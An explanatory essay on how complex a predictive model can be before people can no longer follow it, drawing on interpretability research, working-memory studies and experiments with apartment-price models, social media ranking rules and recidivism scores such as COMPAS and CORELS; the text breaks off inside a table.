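# The limit of human comprehensibility for predictive models, and whether AI can extend it

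## What it means to follow a model, and what makes one complex

A predictive model is a procedure that takes known facts about a case and predicts something unknown, such as whether a borrower will repay, what an apartment will sell for, or which word comes next in a sentence. *To Explain or to Predict?* (Shmueli, 2010) counts any method that produces predictions, so the term covers both a nurse's three-question checklist and the system behind a chatbot. Most models today come from training, in which a computer adjusts the numbers inside the model, called parameters, until the predictions fit a large set of past cases. The number of parameters ranges from a handful in small models to billions in large language models.

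People have practical reasons for wanting to follow a model. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, retells the case of a model that predicted deaths from pneumonia and assigned a lower risk to patients who also had asthma. This was correct in the data, because hospitals treated asthmatic patients more aggressively and so fewer of them died. But a hospital that used the model to decide whom to treat first would have given those patients low priority. Good scores on past patients would not have revealed the fault, but a doctor who could read the model might well have spotted it.

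How far someone can follow a model depends on the person. *When is big data too big?* (2016) summarises the work of the computer scientist Michael Gleicher, who defines comprehensibility by what the various people involved can understand. The *comprehensibility limit* is therefore the complexity beyond which a given person, with given time and tools, can no longer predict or trace a model. Tools matter a good deal because they range from a pencil to another AI system.

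### Accuracy and log loss

The simplest score for a model is accuracy, the share of cases it predicts correctly. Accuracy does not reflect the model's confidence, which is a drawback when the model outputs probabilities. Log loss does reflect confidence. It is the average of −ln p over all cases, where p is the probability the model gave to what actually happened. Lower is better, and zero is perfect.

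Suppose two forecasters each predict rain on ten days, and rain falls on eight of them. One puts the chance of rain at 80% every day, the other at 99%. Both have an accuracy of 80%, but the cautious forecaster has a log loss of 0.50 and the bold one 0.93. The bold forecaster gave dry weather only a 1% chance, so the loss on each dry day is −ln 0.01, or about 4.6.

Developers score language models in the same way. A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and outputs a probability for every token that might come next. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) found that the average log loss per token fell smoothly as models grew. Given enough data, each doubling of the number of parameters cut the loss by about 5%. Pursuing these small gains is one way models came to have billions of parameters.

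A model can score well without being a true picture of the world. Shmueli shows that a "wrong" model can sometimes predict better than the correct one. Part of a model's error comes from having the wrong form, and part from estimating its parameters on a limited sample. A false but simple model has less to estimate, so its total error can be lower. Someone who follows such a model perfectly may still have learned little about the thing it predicts.

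### Knowing what a model does and knowing how

A person has *behavioural understanding* of a model if they can predict its output for a new input. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) describes a direct test of this, called forward simulation. People are given an explanation and an input, and have to work out the model's output, whether or not that output is correct. A person has *mechanistic understanding* of a model if they can state the internal steps it takes to reach its output. A model is *opaque* to a person who has no mechanistic understanding of it.

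A person can have either kind of understanding without the other. Almost anyone can predict that a chatbot will complete "the capital of France is" with "Paris" without knowing how the chatbot works internally. The opposite happens with a textbook model of an insect population, in which next year's population is 3.9 × this year's × (1 − this year's), measured as a fraction of the most the habitat can hold. A schoolchild can state every step, but hardly anyone could say whether the population will be high or low in year 50 without doing the arithmetic year by year.

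Knowing how a model behaves is also not enough to know how it works, because models with the same outputs may compute them in radically different ways (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside*). One may rely on features that hold up in new settings and another on a shortcut that fails there, and we can't distinguish them with tests that both pass.

Understanding can also be local or global. Doshi-Velez and Kim call it local when a person knows the reasons for one decision, such as the rejection of a loan application, and global when they know the general patterns. People can understand some decision trees locally but not globally. A decision tree is a flow chart of yes-or-no tests. Each case enters at the top, takes a branch at every test and ends at a "leaf" that holds the prediction. The tree's depth is the number of tests on its longest path. If a tree of depth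 20 rejects a loan application, the applicant can read the 20 or fewer tests that led to the rejection. But the whole tree may have a million leaves, which is too many for anyone to keep in mind.

Lipton distinguishes three senses in which a model can be transparent, according to what a person has a grip on:

- **Simulatability** concerns the whole model. A person can take the input and the parameters and, in reasonable time, step through every calculation. What counts as reasonable is subjective, but Lipton thinks that human cognition is limited enough to keep the disagreement within several orders of magnitude.
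- **Decomposability** concerns the parts. Each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive meaning, as when one test in a tree picks out patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150. Such meanings can be fragile. In a model that adds up weighted inputs, vaccination may appear to raise or lower the risk of flu, depending on whether the inputs also include old age or immune deficiency.
- **Algorithmic transparency** concerns the training procedure. For simple linear models, mathematicians can prove that training arrives at a unique solution. For deep neural networks Lipton found no comparable guarantee.

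Engineers write the training procedure, but knowing it reveals little about the resulting model because, as Barez and colleagues put it, the procedure specifies how models learn, not what they learn. No family of models is inherently transparent. Lipton argues that a linear model with enough inputs, an unwieldy list of rules or a deep tree can be less transparent than a compact neural network. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still uses these categories, and keeps its standard decision trees simulatable by capping their depth.

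### Faithful explanations

When a model is too big to follow step by step, people rely on explanations of it. *Faithfulness* is how closely an explanation matches what the model does. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, contrast it with plausibility, which is how convincing people find the explanation. They consider a judge who receives a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, with an explanation that the judge takes to be the model's reasoning. A convincing but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome in this case.

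An explanation can be useful without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine software that highlights the words supposedly behind a model's answer. It highlights random content words when the answer is right and random punctuation marks when the answer is wrong. Users would put more trust in answers with sensible-looking highlights and so make better decisions, even though the highlights don't reflect how the model works.

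It also matters what the explanation is supposed to match. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, distinguish behavioural faithfulness, where the explanation and the model produce the same outputs, from explanatory faithfulness, where their steps match as well. If a calculator multiplies 6 by 7 by adding six sevens, the explanation that it looks the answer up in a times table gives the right output every time but describes the wrong mechanism.

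Jacovi and Goldberg expect that we will probably never find strictly faithful explanations, because an explanation is an approximation and loses information. This is slightly too strong as a general claim, since a shorter description can be exact if the model contains repetition, but it seems a fair expectation for large trained networks. Jacovi and Goldberg advise treating faithfulness as a matter of degree and asking whether an explanation is faithful enough for a given model, task or range of inputs.

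### What a neural network computes

Neural networks are the hardest models for people to understand. A neural network consists of simple computing units called neurons, usually arranged in layers. Each neuron multiplies each number it receives from the previous layer by a weight, adds up the results and a constant, and outputs a single number based on the total. Often, this is the total itself if it is positive and zero otherwise. An *activation* is the number that a neuron outputs for a particular input, or the list of numbers that a larger part of the network outputs. The weights and constants, called parameters, stay fixed after training, while the activations depend on the input.

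In *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019) wrote out all the arithmetic of one tiny network with inputs −85 and −17. One neuron computes (−85 × −2.42) + (−17 × 0) + 0.84 = 206.54, and outputs 206.54. Its neighbour computes (−85 × 1.32) + (−17 × 0.06) + 0.31 = −112.91, and outputs 0. Language models also have components that move information between positions in the text, but they mostly multiply and add in this same way, and each step is easy.

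### Three measures of complexity

Three measures of a model's complexity are the number of inputs it uses, the number of steps it takes to produce one prediction, and its *description length*, which is the number of bits in a full specification of the model. The length of the shortest possible specification is the model's Kolmogorov complexity, which appears in a theorem discussed later. These measures can rank the same models quite differently, as some invented examples show.

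| Model | Inputs | Steps for one prediction | Full specification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree of depth 3 | up to 7 | 3 comparisons | 7 tests, 8 predictions |
| Decision tree of depth 20 | 10 | 20 comparisons | about 1 million tests |
| Insect population, 1,000 years ahead | 1 | 3,000 operations | one line |
| Weighted sum of 10,000 inputs | 10,000 | about 20,000 operations | 10,000 weights |

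The insect model has the fewest inputs and the shortest specification, but it takes 150 times as many steps as the deep tree. The deep tree has by far the longest specification, but a person would take less than a minute to run it. Lipton noticed that the number of tests in a tree can grow much faster than the number on any one path. He suggested that simulatability may have two subtypes, one based on the size of the model and one on the computation needed for a prediction. The complexity of an explanation also depends on the goals, prior knowledge and computing ability of whoever is interpreting it, as Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026) note in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*.

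### How soon tracing fails

The time it takes to trace a model by hand depends on the number of steps. At one step per second, the depth-3 tree takes three seconds. People often get better predictions by training many trees and combining their outputs. Tracing 500 trees of depth 10 takes up to 5,000 comparisons, or about 83 minutes, which is tedious but possible for a determined person.

A language model with 32 billion parameters, all used in every prediction, performs roughly 64 billion operations per token. At one operation a second, that would take about 2,000 years, and an answer of 500 tokens would take about a million. This estimate follows Kaplan and colleagues, who count about two operations per parameter for each token, one multiplication and one addition, plus an amount that depends on the length of the text. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language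 Models* (2026) uses the same count.

How to count operations is debatable. Slack and colleagues count looking up a value, checking whether the path has ended and choosing a branch as separate operations, so a path of five tests comes to 17 operations. But they also measured how well people could follow models, and many struggled even with small ones. They recruited 1,000 people online to run small models by hand, with the arithmetic laid out for them, and analysed the 930 who passed an attention check and said they had fully tried. Every answer was yes or no, so guessing would be right half the time. On decision trees, 717 people (77%) got the right output, compared with 592 (64%) on logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum into a probability, and 556 (60%) on tiny neural networks. Some people spent more than half an hour on a network. When the researchers then changed an input slightly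 and asked for the new output, only 499 (54%) were right about the networks, which is statistically indistinguishable from guessing.

Slack and colleagues suggest that people struggle with models of more than about 100 operations. The evidence for that number is thin. Only the neural networks were that long, so people may have struggled because of the type of model rather than its length, and trees were the only models for which accuracy clearly fell as the number of operations rose. An expert with a spreadsheet would surely do better than a participant earning $3.50, perhaps a hundred times better. But the exact limit hardly matters here, because 64 billion operations is 640 million times the suggested one.

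Tracing would be a poor way to understand the model anyway. Someone who finished the 2,000 years of arithmetic would have produced one token and would have no general idea of what the model does. Anyone with the parameters and the code that runs them already has a complete and exact description of the model, but it is 32 billion numbers long.

So a person can follow a large model only if it has a summary short enough to grasp and faithful enough to rely on, and only if someone can find that summary. Gauderis and colleagues treat the search as an optimisation problem, in which one sets a minimum level of faithfulness and looks for the least complex explanation that meets it. Even that explanation may not be short. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) describes the existence of a human-understandable account as a belief that guides research on the insides of networks,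 and Barez and colleagues cite work suggesting that some internal computations may have no faithful description in natural language. A short summary could also exist without anyone finding it. A person who saw only a list of the yearly insect populations might study it for a long time without guessing the one-line rule that produced it.

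## Apartment prices and social media feeds: experiments on how much people can follow

A summary of a model helps only people who can keep it in mind, and people can keep little in mind at once. Psychologists use the term *working memory* for the mental workspace that holds information for a few seconds while a person uses it, as when someone adds two prices without paper.

### Seven items or four chunks

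George Miller suggested that people can hold about seven items in mind, such as the digits 9 1 7 0 3 1 2. Nelson Cowan later put the figure at about four chunks. A chunk is a group of items that a person treats as a unit because it means something to them. The string 911 007 101 123 has twelve digits, but for many people it is four chunks, including 911, an emergency number, and 007, a fictional spy's code number. *The Relation Between Memory Speed and Capacity*, which gives both examples, adds that capacity varies with the material. People can recall about eight digits or nearly six concrete words, but only four or five colours and one or two shaded cubes.

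Psychologists still disagree about how the limit works. According to *Adaptive chunking improves effective working memory capacity*, some think memory has about four slots and people forget whatever doesn't fit, while others think people can store any number of items, but less precisely as the number grows. Someone trying to follow a model has much the same problem on either account, because taking in another weight or rule means forgetting one of the others or remembering it less precisely.

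Chunking is the main way around the limit. Chunks can contain other chunks. *The Emergence of Miller's Magic Number on a Sparse Distributed Memory* (Linhares, Chada and Aranha, 2011) notes that strokes make up letters, letters make up words, and words make up phrases and paragraphs. *Colors, characters, locations, and shapes* describes an experiment by Chen and Cowan in which people were kept from silently rehearsing a list of words. The participants recalled about three chunks, whether each chunk was a single word or a pair they had learned well, so they remembered twice as many words with pairs. Working memory therefore limits the number of chunks a person can handle, but how much each chunk holds depends on what the person already knows.

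Links between items seem to be harder to keep in mind than the items themselves. In *Working Memory Capacity Limits Memory for Bindings*, Oberauer (2019) tested people on word lists of different lengths. They made more errors on longer lists, but they mostly confused the right word with another word from the same list and very rarely chose a word that wasn't on it. They still knew which words they had seen but had lost track of which word went where. This would make a model hard to follow, because a model consists largely of links, such as which weight belongs to which input.

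Halford, Baker and colleagues (2005), in *How many variables can humans process?*, tested how many linked variables people can think about together. They used statistical interactions because people can't easily break them into chunks. Suppose a second bathroom adds more to the price of a large apartment than to the price of a small one. That is a two-way interaction, since the effect of bathrooms depends on size. If that difference is greater in Manhattan than in Queens, the interaction is three-way, and if this contrast between the boroughs has grown since 2010, it is four-way. To understand the four-way interaction, one has to consider bathrooms, size, borough and year at once.

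The participants were 30 academics used to reading this kind of data. Each problem consisted of bar graphs and an unfinished description, which they had to complete to match the graphs. Their accuracy and speed fell significantly from three-way to four-way interactions, and on five-way interactions they did no better than chance. One participant said, "I kept losing information," according to *How Much Can Your Mind Keep Track Of?* (2005), a press summary of the experiment.

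Halford concluded that people can handle at most four variables at a time. He also suggested, in the University of Queensland's *How much information is too much information?* (2005), that we would be unable to understand a five-dimensional world. That goes too far, because mathematicians routinely prove things about five-dimensional spaces using algebra, without picturing them. The experiment measured what people can grasp at once, and they can work out more with time and tools. The sample was also small, though if experienced academics had to guess, the general public would hardly do better.

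For predictive models, the result implies that the number of inputs matters less than how they combine. A person with pen and paper can work through a model that adds up 20 weighted inputs by taking one input at a time, because the inputs don't interact. If the effect of each of five inputs depends on the other four, hardly anyone could grasp the model as a whole, even though it may be shorter to write down. Halford warned that an overloaded worker may fall back on a simplified version of the task and make the wrong decision, and someone reading a complicated model could easily do the same without noticing.

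### Longer rules mostly cost time

When a model can be broken into parts, adding more parts mostly makes people slower. In *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) gave people sets of if-then rules that varied in the number of lines, the number of terms per line, the number of new concepts and how often variables were repeated. Increasing any of the four tended to lengthen the time people took to reach a correct answer. New concepts slowed people down considerably more than repeated variables did, as expected if each new concept takes up a chunk.

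Complexity had much less effect on accuracy. Lage and colleagues found no significant connection between the two across six such experiments with 150 people in each, according to Slack and colleagues. *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (2018) describes similar experiments with rules about recipes and clinical cases, in which complexity also had strong effects on time and satisfaction but little effect on accuracy. A more complex task may even make some people think more slowly and carefully.

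Slack and colleagues found larger effects on accuracy when people ran models by hand, partly because they counted someone as following a model only if that person got the output right both before and after a change to the input. With decision trees, 594 of 930 people (64%) got both right, compared with 425 (46%) with logistic regression and 337 (36%) with tiny neural networks. Guessing would get both right about 25% of the time. The researchers had planned to include models with ten inputs, but they stopped at five because people took too long in pilot runs.

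The experiments don't really conflict, since they used different models and different tasks. People were less accurate with longer trees but still did better than chance, whereas Halford found that people performed at chance with five interacting variables. A person reading a tree has to keep in mind only the current test and the branch that follows from it.

### Apartment prices with two weights or eight

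Running a model by hand is an odd thing to ask of anyone. More often, people see a model's prediction and have to decide how far to believe it. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, studied this situation in four experiments with 3,800 people. Their model estimated the selling prices of apartments on New York's Upper West Side with a simple formula:

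price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

For a 750-square-foot apartment with one bathroom, the formula gives $840,000. A second version of the model used eight inputs, adding facts such as the number of bedrooms, the maintenance fee and the distance to the subway. It kept the same weights for bathrooms and size, and the researchers chose apartments for which the two versions gave the same prediction to the nearest $100,000. Both versions explained 82% of the variance in prices.

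The first experiment had 1,250 participants. Some used the two-input version of the model and others the eight-input version, and about half of each group saw the weights while the rest saw only the prediction. Another group had no model. Everyone saw all eight facts about every apartment. Because the predictions were also the same (with one exception, described below), differences between the groups with a model had to come from how the researchers presented it.

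After practising on ten apartments, people went through twelve new ones. For each, they guessed the model's prediction, saw the actual prediction, and then estimated the selling price themselves.

The people who saw two weights were clearly the best at guessing the model's prediction. Those who saw eight weights were the worst, behind even those who saw no weights. The eight weights described the model completely and exactly, and the model was a plain weighted sum with no interactions, so people who saw them could have found the right answer every time with a calculator, but few can have done so. With only eight weights, people already followed the model much less well than they could have with some effort.

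Seeing the weights didn't help people use the model either. On ordinary apartments, people who saw the model's two weights followed its predictions no more closely than people given the eight-input version with its weights hidden. On average, people would have been more accurate if they had copied the model's predictions instead of adjusting them.

### Weights in view, mistakes overlooked

The last two apartments in the experiment tested whether people would notice when the model was badly wrong. One was a real apartment with one bedroom, two bathrooms and 750 square feet. It had sold for $649,000, but the formula gives $1.19 million. (This was the exception mentioned above, where the eight-input version gave about $1.10 million.) The researchers invented the other apartment, which had one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet. The formula gives about $1.5 million for it. The formula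 goes wrong because it adds $350,000 for every bathroom, even in a one-bedroom apartment.

Surprisingly, people who saw the model's weights were worse at spotting this than people who did not. They stayed closer to the model's inflated prediction for the three-bathroom apartment, and their price estimates for the two-bathroom apartment were further from the truth. People who had no model made the best estimates for the two-bathroom apartment, although having a model had clearly helped with ordinary apartments.

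The next three experiments narrowed down the cause:

- In the second experiment, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues divided all prices by ten, in case New York prices had confused people from elsewhere. The 750 new participants behaved in much the same way.
- In the third, 1,000 people estimated all twelve prices before they knew there would be a model, and could then revise their estimates. This time, people who saw the weights were no worse at correcting the model's mistakes.
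- In the fourth, with 800 people, some participants saw a message in red that an apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Without the message, people who saw the weights again stayed closer to the inflated predictions. With it, there was no significant difference between visible and hidden weights.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think that the weights overload people with information, so they fail to notice how strange the apartment is. The last two experiments fit this explanation well, because something in both drew attention to the apartment itself. Another possibility is that visible weights make a model look more trustworthy, but the evidence for that is weaker. In the first experiment, people who saw two weights were a quarter of a point more confident in the model, on a five-point scale, than people with the hidden eight-input version. In the second experiment,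 the difference was not significant.

The researchers did find the model's fault by looking at its weights. They noticed the large weight on bathrooms and designed the unusual apartments around it, which would have been much harder with a hidden model. So mechanistic understanding is useful to someone who is checking a model and has time to think about where it might fail, but it seems less useful to someone with a dozen apartments to price.

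These results all come from laypeople using one kind of model for one kind of decision. An estate agent would probably have noticed that a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms is unusual, whether or not they could see the model's weights.

### Twenty-five ways to rank a feed

Most people never see the weights of the models they deal with. On social media, for example, they see posts in a certain order and have to guess why. The ranking algorithm is the model that scores the posts and puts the highest-scoring ones at the top. It can be anything from a sort by date to a large neural network. Intuitively, people should be able to predict a feed sorted by date but not one ranked by a large neural network.

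Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2026), in *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms*, argue that this is the wrong way to divide them. In their theory, people can accurately predict what an algorithm will do if it meets three criteria, and can't if it fails any one of them:

- **Available:** the idea behind the algorithm comes to mind easily. Most people can't predict an algorithm that separates American crows from common ravens, because they don't know what distinguishes the two.
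- **Compact:** the algorithm's behaviour amounts to one familiar concept, or a few that fit together naturally. An algorithm that flags ten unrelated dog breeds and ignores all the others would fail, even for an expert on dogs.
- **Aligned:** the person and the algorithm apply the concept in the same way. A program that is supposed to tell cats from dogs but often gets it wrong would fail.

The criteria follow the steps people take to work out how a device behaves: recognising what it responds to, forming a single idea of it, and then applying that idea to new cases. The compactness criterion comes directly from research on chunking. An algorithm that ranks posts by a mixture of likes, replies and views can still be compact for someone who thinks of all three as "engagement".

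To test the theory, Popowski and colleagues built 25 ranking algorithms and classified each of them by the three criteria. Five of the 25 give an idea of the range:

| Ranking rule | Available | Compact | Aligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most likes | yes | yes | yes |
| How factual a post sounds, as rated by the language model GPT-4o | yes | yes | yes |
| Commas as a share of all punctuation | no | yes | yes |
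| (Likes − 20 × retweets) ÷ views | yes | no | yes |
| Most likes, with some posts swapped at random | yes | yes | no |

They then recruited 1,250 people, about 50 for each algorithm. Each participant saw a feed of political posts from Twitter/X, some ranked very high by the algorithm and some very low, but wasn't told the rule. After studying the feed for at least a minute, participants answered ten practice questions with feedback and 30 test questions without. Each question showed two new posts and asked which one the algorithm would rank higher, so guessing would be right half the time.

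People answered 85% of the 30 test questions correctly when the algorithm met all three criteria and 54% when it didn't. Their accuracy was 79.6% for the least predictable algorithm that met all three, and 61.6% for the most predictable of the others. Popowski and colleagues found no evidence that meeting just one or two of the criteria helped.

The predictable algorithms included three that rely on language models or similar networks, which rank posts by how factual they sound, by writing quality, and by severe toxicity. The unpredictable ones included ranking by the number of commas, the number of first-person pronouns, and the share of odd digits in the numbers of likes and views. People scored within ten percentage points of guessing on almost all of the unpredictable algorithms.

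### Complicated to compute, simple to think about

People could predict GPT-4o's ratings but not the comma counts, the opposite of what any of the usual measures of complexity would suggest. The comma rule takes one line to write and a few seconds to carry out, while tracing GPT-4o by hand would take longer than a human lifetime. The results differed because of how complicated each idea was for the person predicting, and almost everyone already has an idea of what separates a news report from an opinion.

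The limits of working memory still apply, but to the person's own theory of the algorithm. When participants described how they thought their feed worked, 652 of the 1,250 named a single factor, 339 named two and 130 named three. Another 85 had no idea, so only about 40 named four or more. A language model with any number of parameters can count as one factor in such a theory if a single concept covers what it does.

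People struggled when no single concept fitted. More than 50 participants described adding factors after they got practice questions wrong. One began with the time of posting, added engagement, and then wondered about political content. Participants rarely specified how the factors in such theories combined. This made the theories hard to disprove and nearly useless for prediction, because some combination of views, retweets and dates could account for almost any order of posts.

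The limit on behavioural understanding depends more on whether people have concepts for what a model does than on how much computation it involves. An opaque model can be well within the limit if it does something people have a word for, while a short formula can be beyond it. Predicting a model's behaviour doesn't require mechanistic understanding, as the people who predicted GPT-4o's ratings knew nothing about how it arrives at them.

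Participants in the comma experiment had to discover the rule from examples, and hardly anyone thought of commas. If Popowski and colleagues had told them the rule, nearly everyone could have applied it, slowly but correctly. The few people whose theory matched the true rule completely were 97.5% accurate. Slack's participants, by contrast, knew exactly what to do and still made mistakes. When a rule is unavailable, the problem is therefore much easier to fix than when the rule is too long or too tangled, because one sentence of explanation is often enough.

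### How well did they really understand the feeds?

The test was easier than predicting a real feed. In each pair, one post came from the top eighth of the ranking and the other from the bottom eighth. GPT-4o rated posts in steps of 0.1, and people would surely have found it harder to tell a post rated 0.6 from one rated 0.7. All of the posts were political, which made differences in tone stand out, and none of the algorithms was personalised as commercial feeds are. The 85% result therefore shows only that people could tell the extremes apart. That may be enough for a user who only wants to know whether a post has any chance of being seen.

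Popowski and colleagues decided for themselves what counts as available, compact or aligned, and some of their decisions are debatable. For example, they classified writing quality as available but not whether a post mentions time, yet people scored above 60% on the latter. They fixed the classification before collecting the data, so they couldn't fit it to the results. But researchers could still easily explain away a future failure of the theory by deciding that the algorithm wasn't compact after all. Popowski and colleagues suggest independent measures, such as asking people to list the rules they would expect to find behind a feed, or using description length to measure compactness. The theory is a promising rule of thumb until someone applies such measures to algorithms that the researchers didn't design.

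The 54% is not an average over a neutral sample of algorithms, because the researchers changed the set after an earlier version of the study. In that version, people did better than chance at predicting a feed ranked by likes divided by views, an algorithm the researchers had classified as not compact. Many participants were using other theories that happened to give the same answers, and accuracy fell in a follow-up with posts for which these theories no longer worked. The researchers then dropped this algorithm from the main experiment and replaced two others. These changes were reasonable, and the researchers report them openly. They also admit that some of the algorithms in the final set are quite contrived.

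The same problem affected the final experiment. About 8% of participants scored 80% or more with a theory that had little or nothing to do with the real rule. One woman put the shorter post on top and was right 87% of the time, although her feed was ranked by a ratio of likes, retweets and views. Two people whose feed was ranked by first-person pronouns scored almost perfectly by ranking posts from certain days lower. These people were lucky in the posts they got, but some coincidences were more systematic. Ranking the less toxic post higher would give the right answer 77% of the time for the factual feed and 85% of the time for the writing-quality feed, so a participant could do well on either by noticing only that rude posts went to the bottom. Very few people in the writing-quality group described the rule exactly, which suggests that many did something like this.

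How much this matters depends on what the understanding is for. Someone who wants to predict tomorrow's feed can use a wrong theory as long as politeness and good writing go together. If many polite but badly written posts arrive, the theory will fail, in the same way that a neural network fails when a shortcut it relies on stops working. The person could not have foreseen this from their past success.

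Even a correct theory has this weakness to some degree. An algorithm counts as aligned if it usually agrees with people about a concept, and people predict it by asking what they would decide themselves. Their predictions fail when the algorithm disagrees with them, which is most likely with unusual inputs and often happens when the prediction matters. Popowski and colleagues give the example of a user who posts about past self-harm to find others in recovery. Casual browsers only need to know that the feed demotes inappropriate content. This user needs to know precisely what counts as inappropriate, and a general idea of the concept isn't enough. Popowski and colleagues accept that anticipating errors often requires knowledge of a model's internals, which their theory doesn't cover.

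The apartment experiments include a clear example of such a failure. Participants who weren't shown the model's weights first saw its prices for a series of ordinary apartments. When they then saw an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, they guessed that the model would predict a lower price than it did. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the participants assumed the model would account for the strange layout, as a sensible person would, but the formula simply added $350,000 for each bathroom.

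## Predicting reoffending: how much accuracy a simple model gives up

A model that people can follow is not much use if it predicts badly. The statistician Leo Breiman wrote in 2001 that accuracy generally requires complex methods, and he called the conflict between accuracy and simplicity the Occam dilemma. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, argues that this conflict does not exist for a large class of problems. Some of the best evidence comes from American courts, where judges deciding on bail, sentencing or parole consult predictions of whether a defendant will reoffend.

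### A 137-question score and three rules

COMPAS is a commercial risk score from the 1990s. According to *Understanding risk with FOTRES?*, defendants answer 137 questions, such as whether their parents ever went to jail and how many of their friends take illegal drugs, and the software turns the answers into a score from 1 to 10. Its owner, Equivant, keeps the formula secret.

In 2018, Julia Dressel and Hany Farid of Dartmouth College compared COMPAS with much simpler methods, using the records of about 7,200 defendants from Broward County, Florida. They trained a logistic regression on seven facts about each defendant. It correctly predicted whether a defendant would reoffend within two years in 66.6% of cases, compared with 65.4% for COMPAS, according to Chicago Policy Review's *Can an Algorithm Identify Repeat Offenders?* A version with only two inputs, age and number of previous convictions,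 was almost exactly as accurate as COMPAS.

Dressel and Farid also described 1,000 of the defendants to 400 people online who had no particular experience of criminal justice. Each person guessed whether 50 defendants would reoffend and learned after each guess whether it was right. Individuals were right 62% of the time on average. Dartmouth's *Court Software May Be No More Accurate than Web Survey Takers* (2018) reports that the majority vote of the 20 people who judged each defendant was right 67% of the time, compared with 65.2% for COMPAS on the same defendants.

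Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, had already found a model short enough to memorise. Their algorithm, CORELS, searches for short lists of if-then rules. On the Broward records it produced this list:

1. If the defendant is male and aged 18 to 20, predict that he will reoffend.
2. Otherwise, if the defendant is 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict reoffending.
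3. Otherwise, if the defendant has more than three prior offences, predict reoffending.
4. Otherwise, predict no reoffending.

The first rule that matches decides the case. A 22-year-old with three prior offences matches rule 2, but a 25-year-old with the same record matches no earlier rule, so the last line applies. On defendants left out of the training data, CORELS lists averaged 66.5% accuracy and COMPAS 66.0%.

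COMPAS may not be a complex model, which weakens this result as evidence for simple ones. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, points out that experts designed COMPAS by hand and that, judging by its documentation, people could understand it if Equivant did not keep it secret. Measuring how much accuracy a simple model gives up requires comparing it with the best complex models.

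Boosted trees are the usual choice for tables of data. Training builds a series of decision trees, each correcting the errors of the ones before it. *Symbolic Branch Networks* (2025) notes that people can interpret the individual trees, but the prediction comes from a great many of them interacting. In *Can nonexperts really emulate statistical learning methods?*, Bansak (2019) trained boosted trees on the seven inputs that Dressel and Farid used and tested them on many random samples of 1,000 defendants.

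| Method, on the Broward records | Inputs | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Always predict no reoffending | 0 | 56% |
| One rule: more than two prior offences | 1 | 65.7% |
| CORELS rule lists | 3 | 66.5% |
| Logistic regression (Dressel and Farid) | 7 | 66.6% |
| Majority vote of 20 lay people | 7 | 67% |
| COMPAS | up to 137 | 65.2–66.0% |
| Logistic regression (Bansak) | 7 | 65.0–70.3% |
| Boosted trees (Bansak) | 7 | 65.7–71.0% |

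The one-rule figure comes from a blog post, *Recidivism*. These tests used different samples of the records, so a one-point difference means little, but the overall pattern is clear enough. A single rule is about ten points more accurate than the constant prediction, and more complex models add perhaps three more.

Log loss separates the methods better than accuracy does. It is about 0.60 for boosted trees, 0.61 for logistic regression and 0.67 for the lay people, if we treat the share who voted "will reoffend" as their predicted probability of reoffending. Always predicting 50% would give 0.69. The lay people were about as accurate as the models but far too confident. The more complex model again gained very little over logistic regression.

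The lay people also had an easy test. In *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* (2020), Lin, Jung and colleagues repeated the experiment and got similar results. They then asked people to predict rearrest for violent crime, and only 11% of defendants were rearrested for one. Without feedback, people were right 60% of the time. COMPAS and a logistic regression were both right 89% of the time, but so would be someone who predicted that nobody would be rearrested. People are therefore a poor substitute for a model on this task, but a simple model was enough to beat them.

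### The gap on a quarter of a million records

*In Pursuit of Interpretable, Fair and Accurate Machine Learning* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2020) made a more thorough comparison. It tested predictions of six categories of crime over six months and over two years, both in Broward County and in Kentucky, where it used about 250,000 records. It compared models by AUC, the chance that a model gives a higher score to a random person who reoffends than to a random person who doesn't, so guessing gets 50%.

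Over two years, the best interpretable and the best complex models differed by 0.3 to 1.7 percentage points in Broward and by 0.7 to 0.9 in Kentucky. Over six months, the differences reached 2.6 points in Broward and 1.5 in Kentucky. Boosted trees performed best among the standard methods on every Kentucky task, so the gap there is small but probably real. With more data, a complex model has a better chance of finding weak patterns.

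The interpretable models that did best were mostly sums of separate curves, one for each input, and one of them had 28 terms based on 14 inputs. Wang and colleagues also trained simpler models, scoring tables that a judge could add up mentally. In Kentucky, these tables did somewhat worse than the other interpretable models. The Kentucky table gives one point for having at least two prior arrests, another for at least three and another for at least five. Totals of 0, 1, 2 and 3 points correspond to risks of 12%, 27%, 50% and 73%.

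Training a model on data from a different place reduced accuracy more than using a simple model did. When Wang and colleagues trained the standard models in Kentucky and tested them in Broward, AUC for predicting general reoffending within two years fell by 3.5 to 6.0 points.

### How CORELS finds a short list

CORELS looks for the rule list with the lowest value of

R = error + λK

where error is the share of training cases the list gets wrong, K is the number of rules, and λ is the price of a rule. If λ is 0.01, an extra rule has to correct at least 1% of all cases to be worth including. The table below shows how this works with invented figures for the best list of each length.

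| Rules | Training error | R if λ = 0.01 | R if λ = 0.001 | Error on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45.0% | 0.450 | 0.450 | 45.0% |
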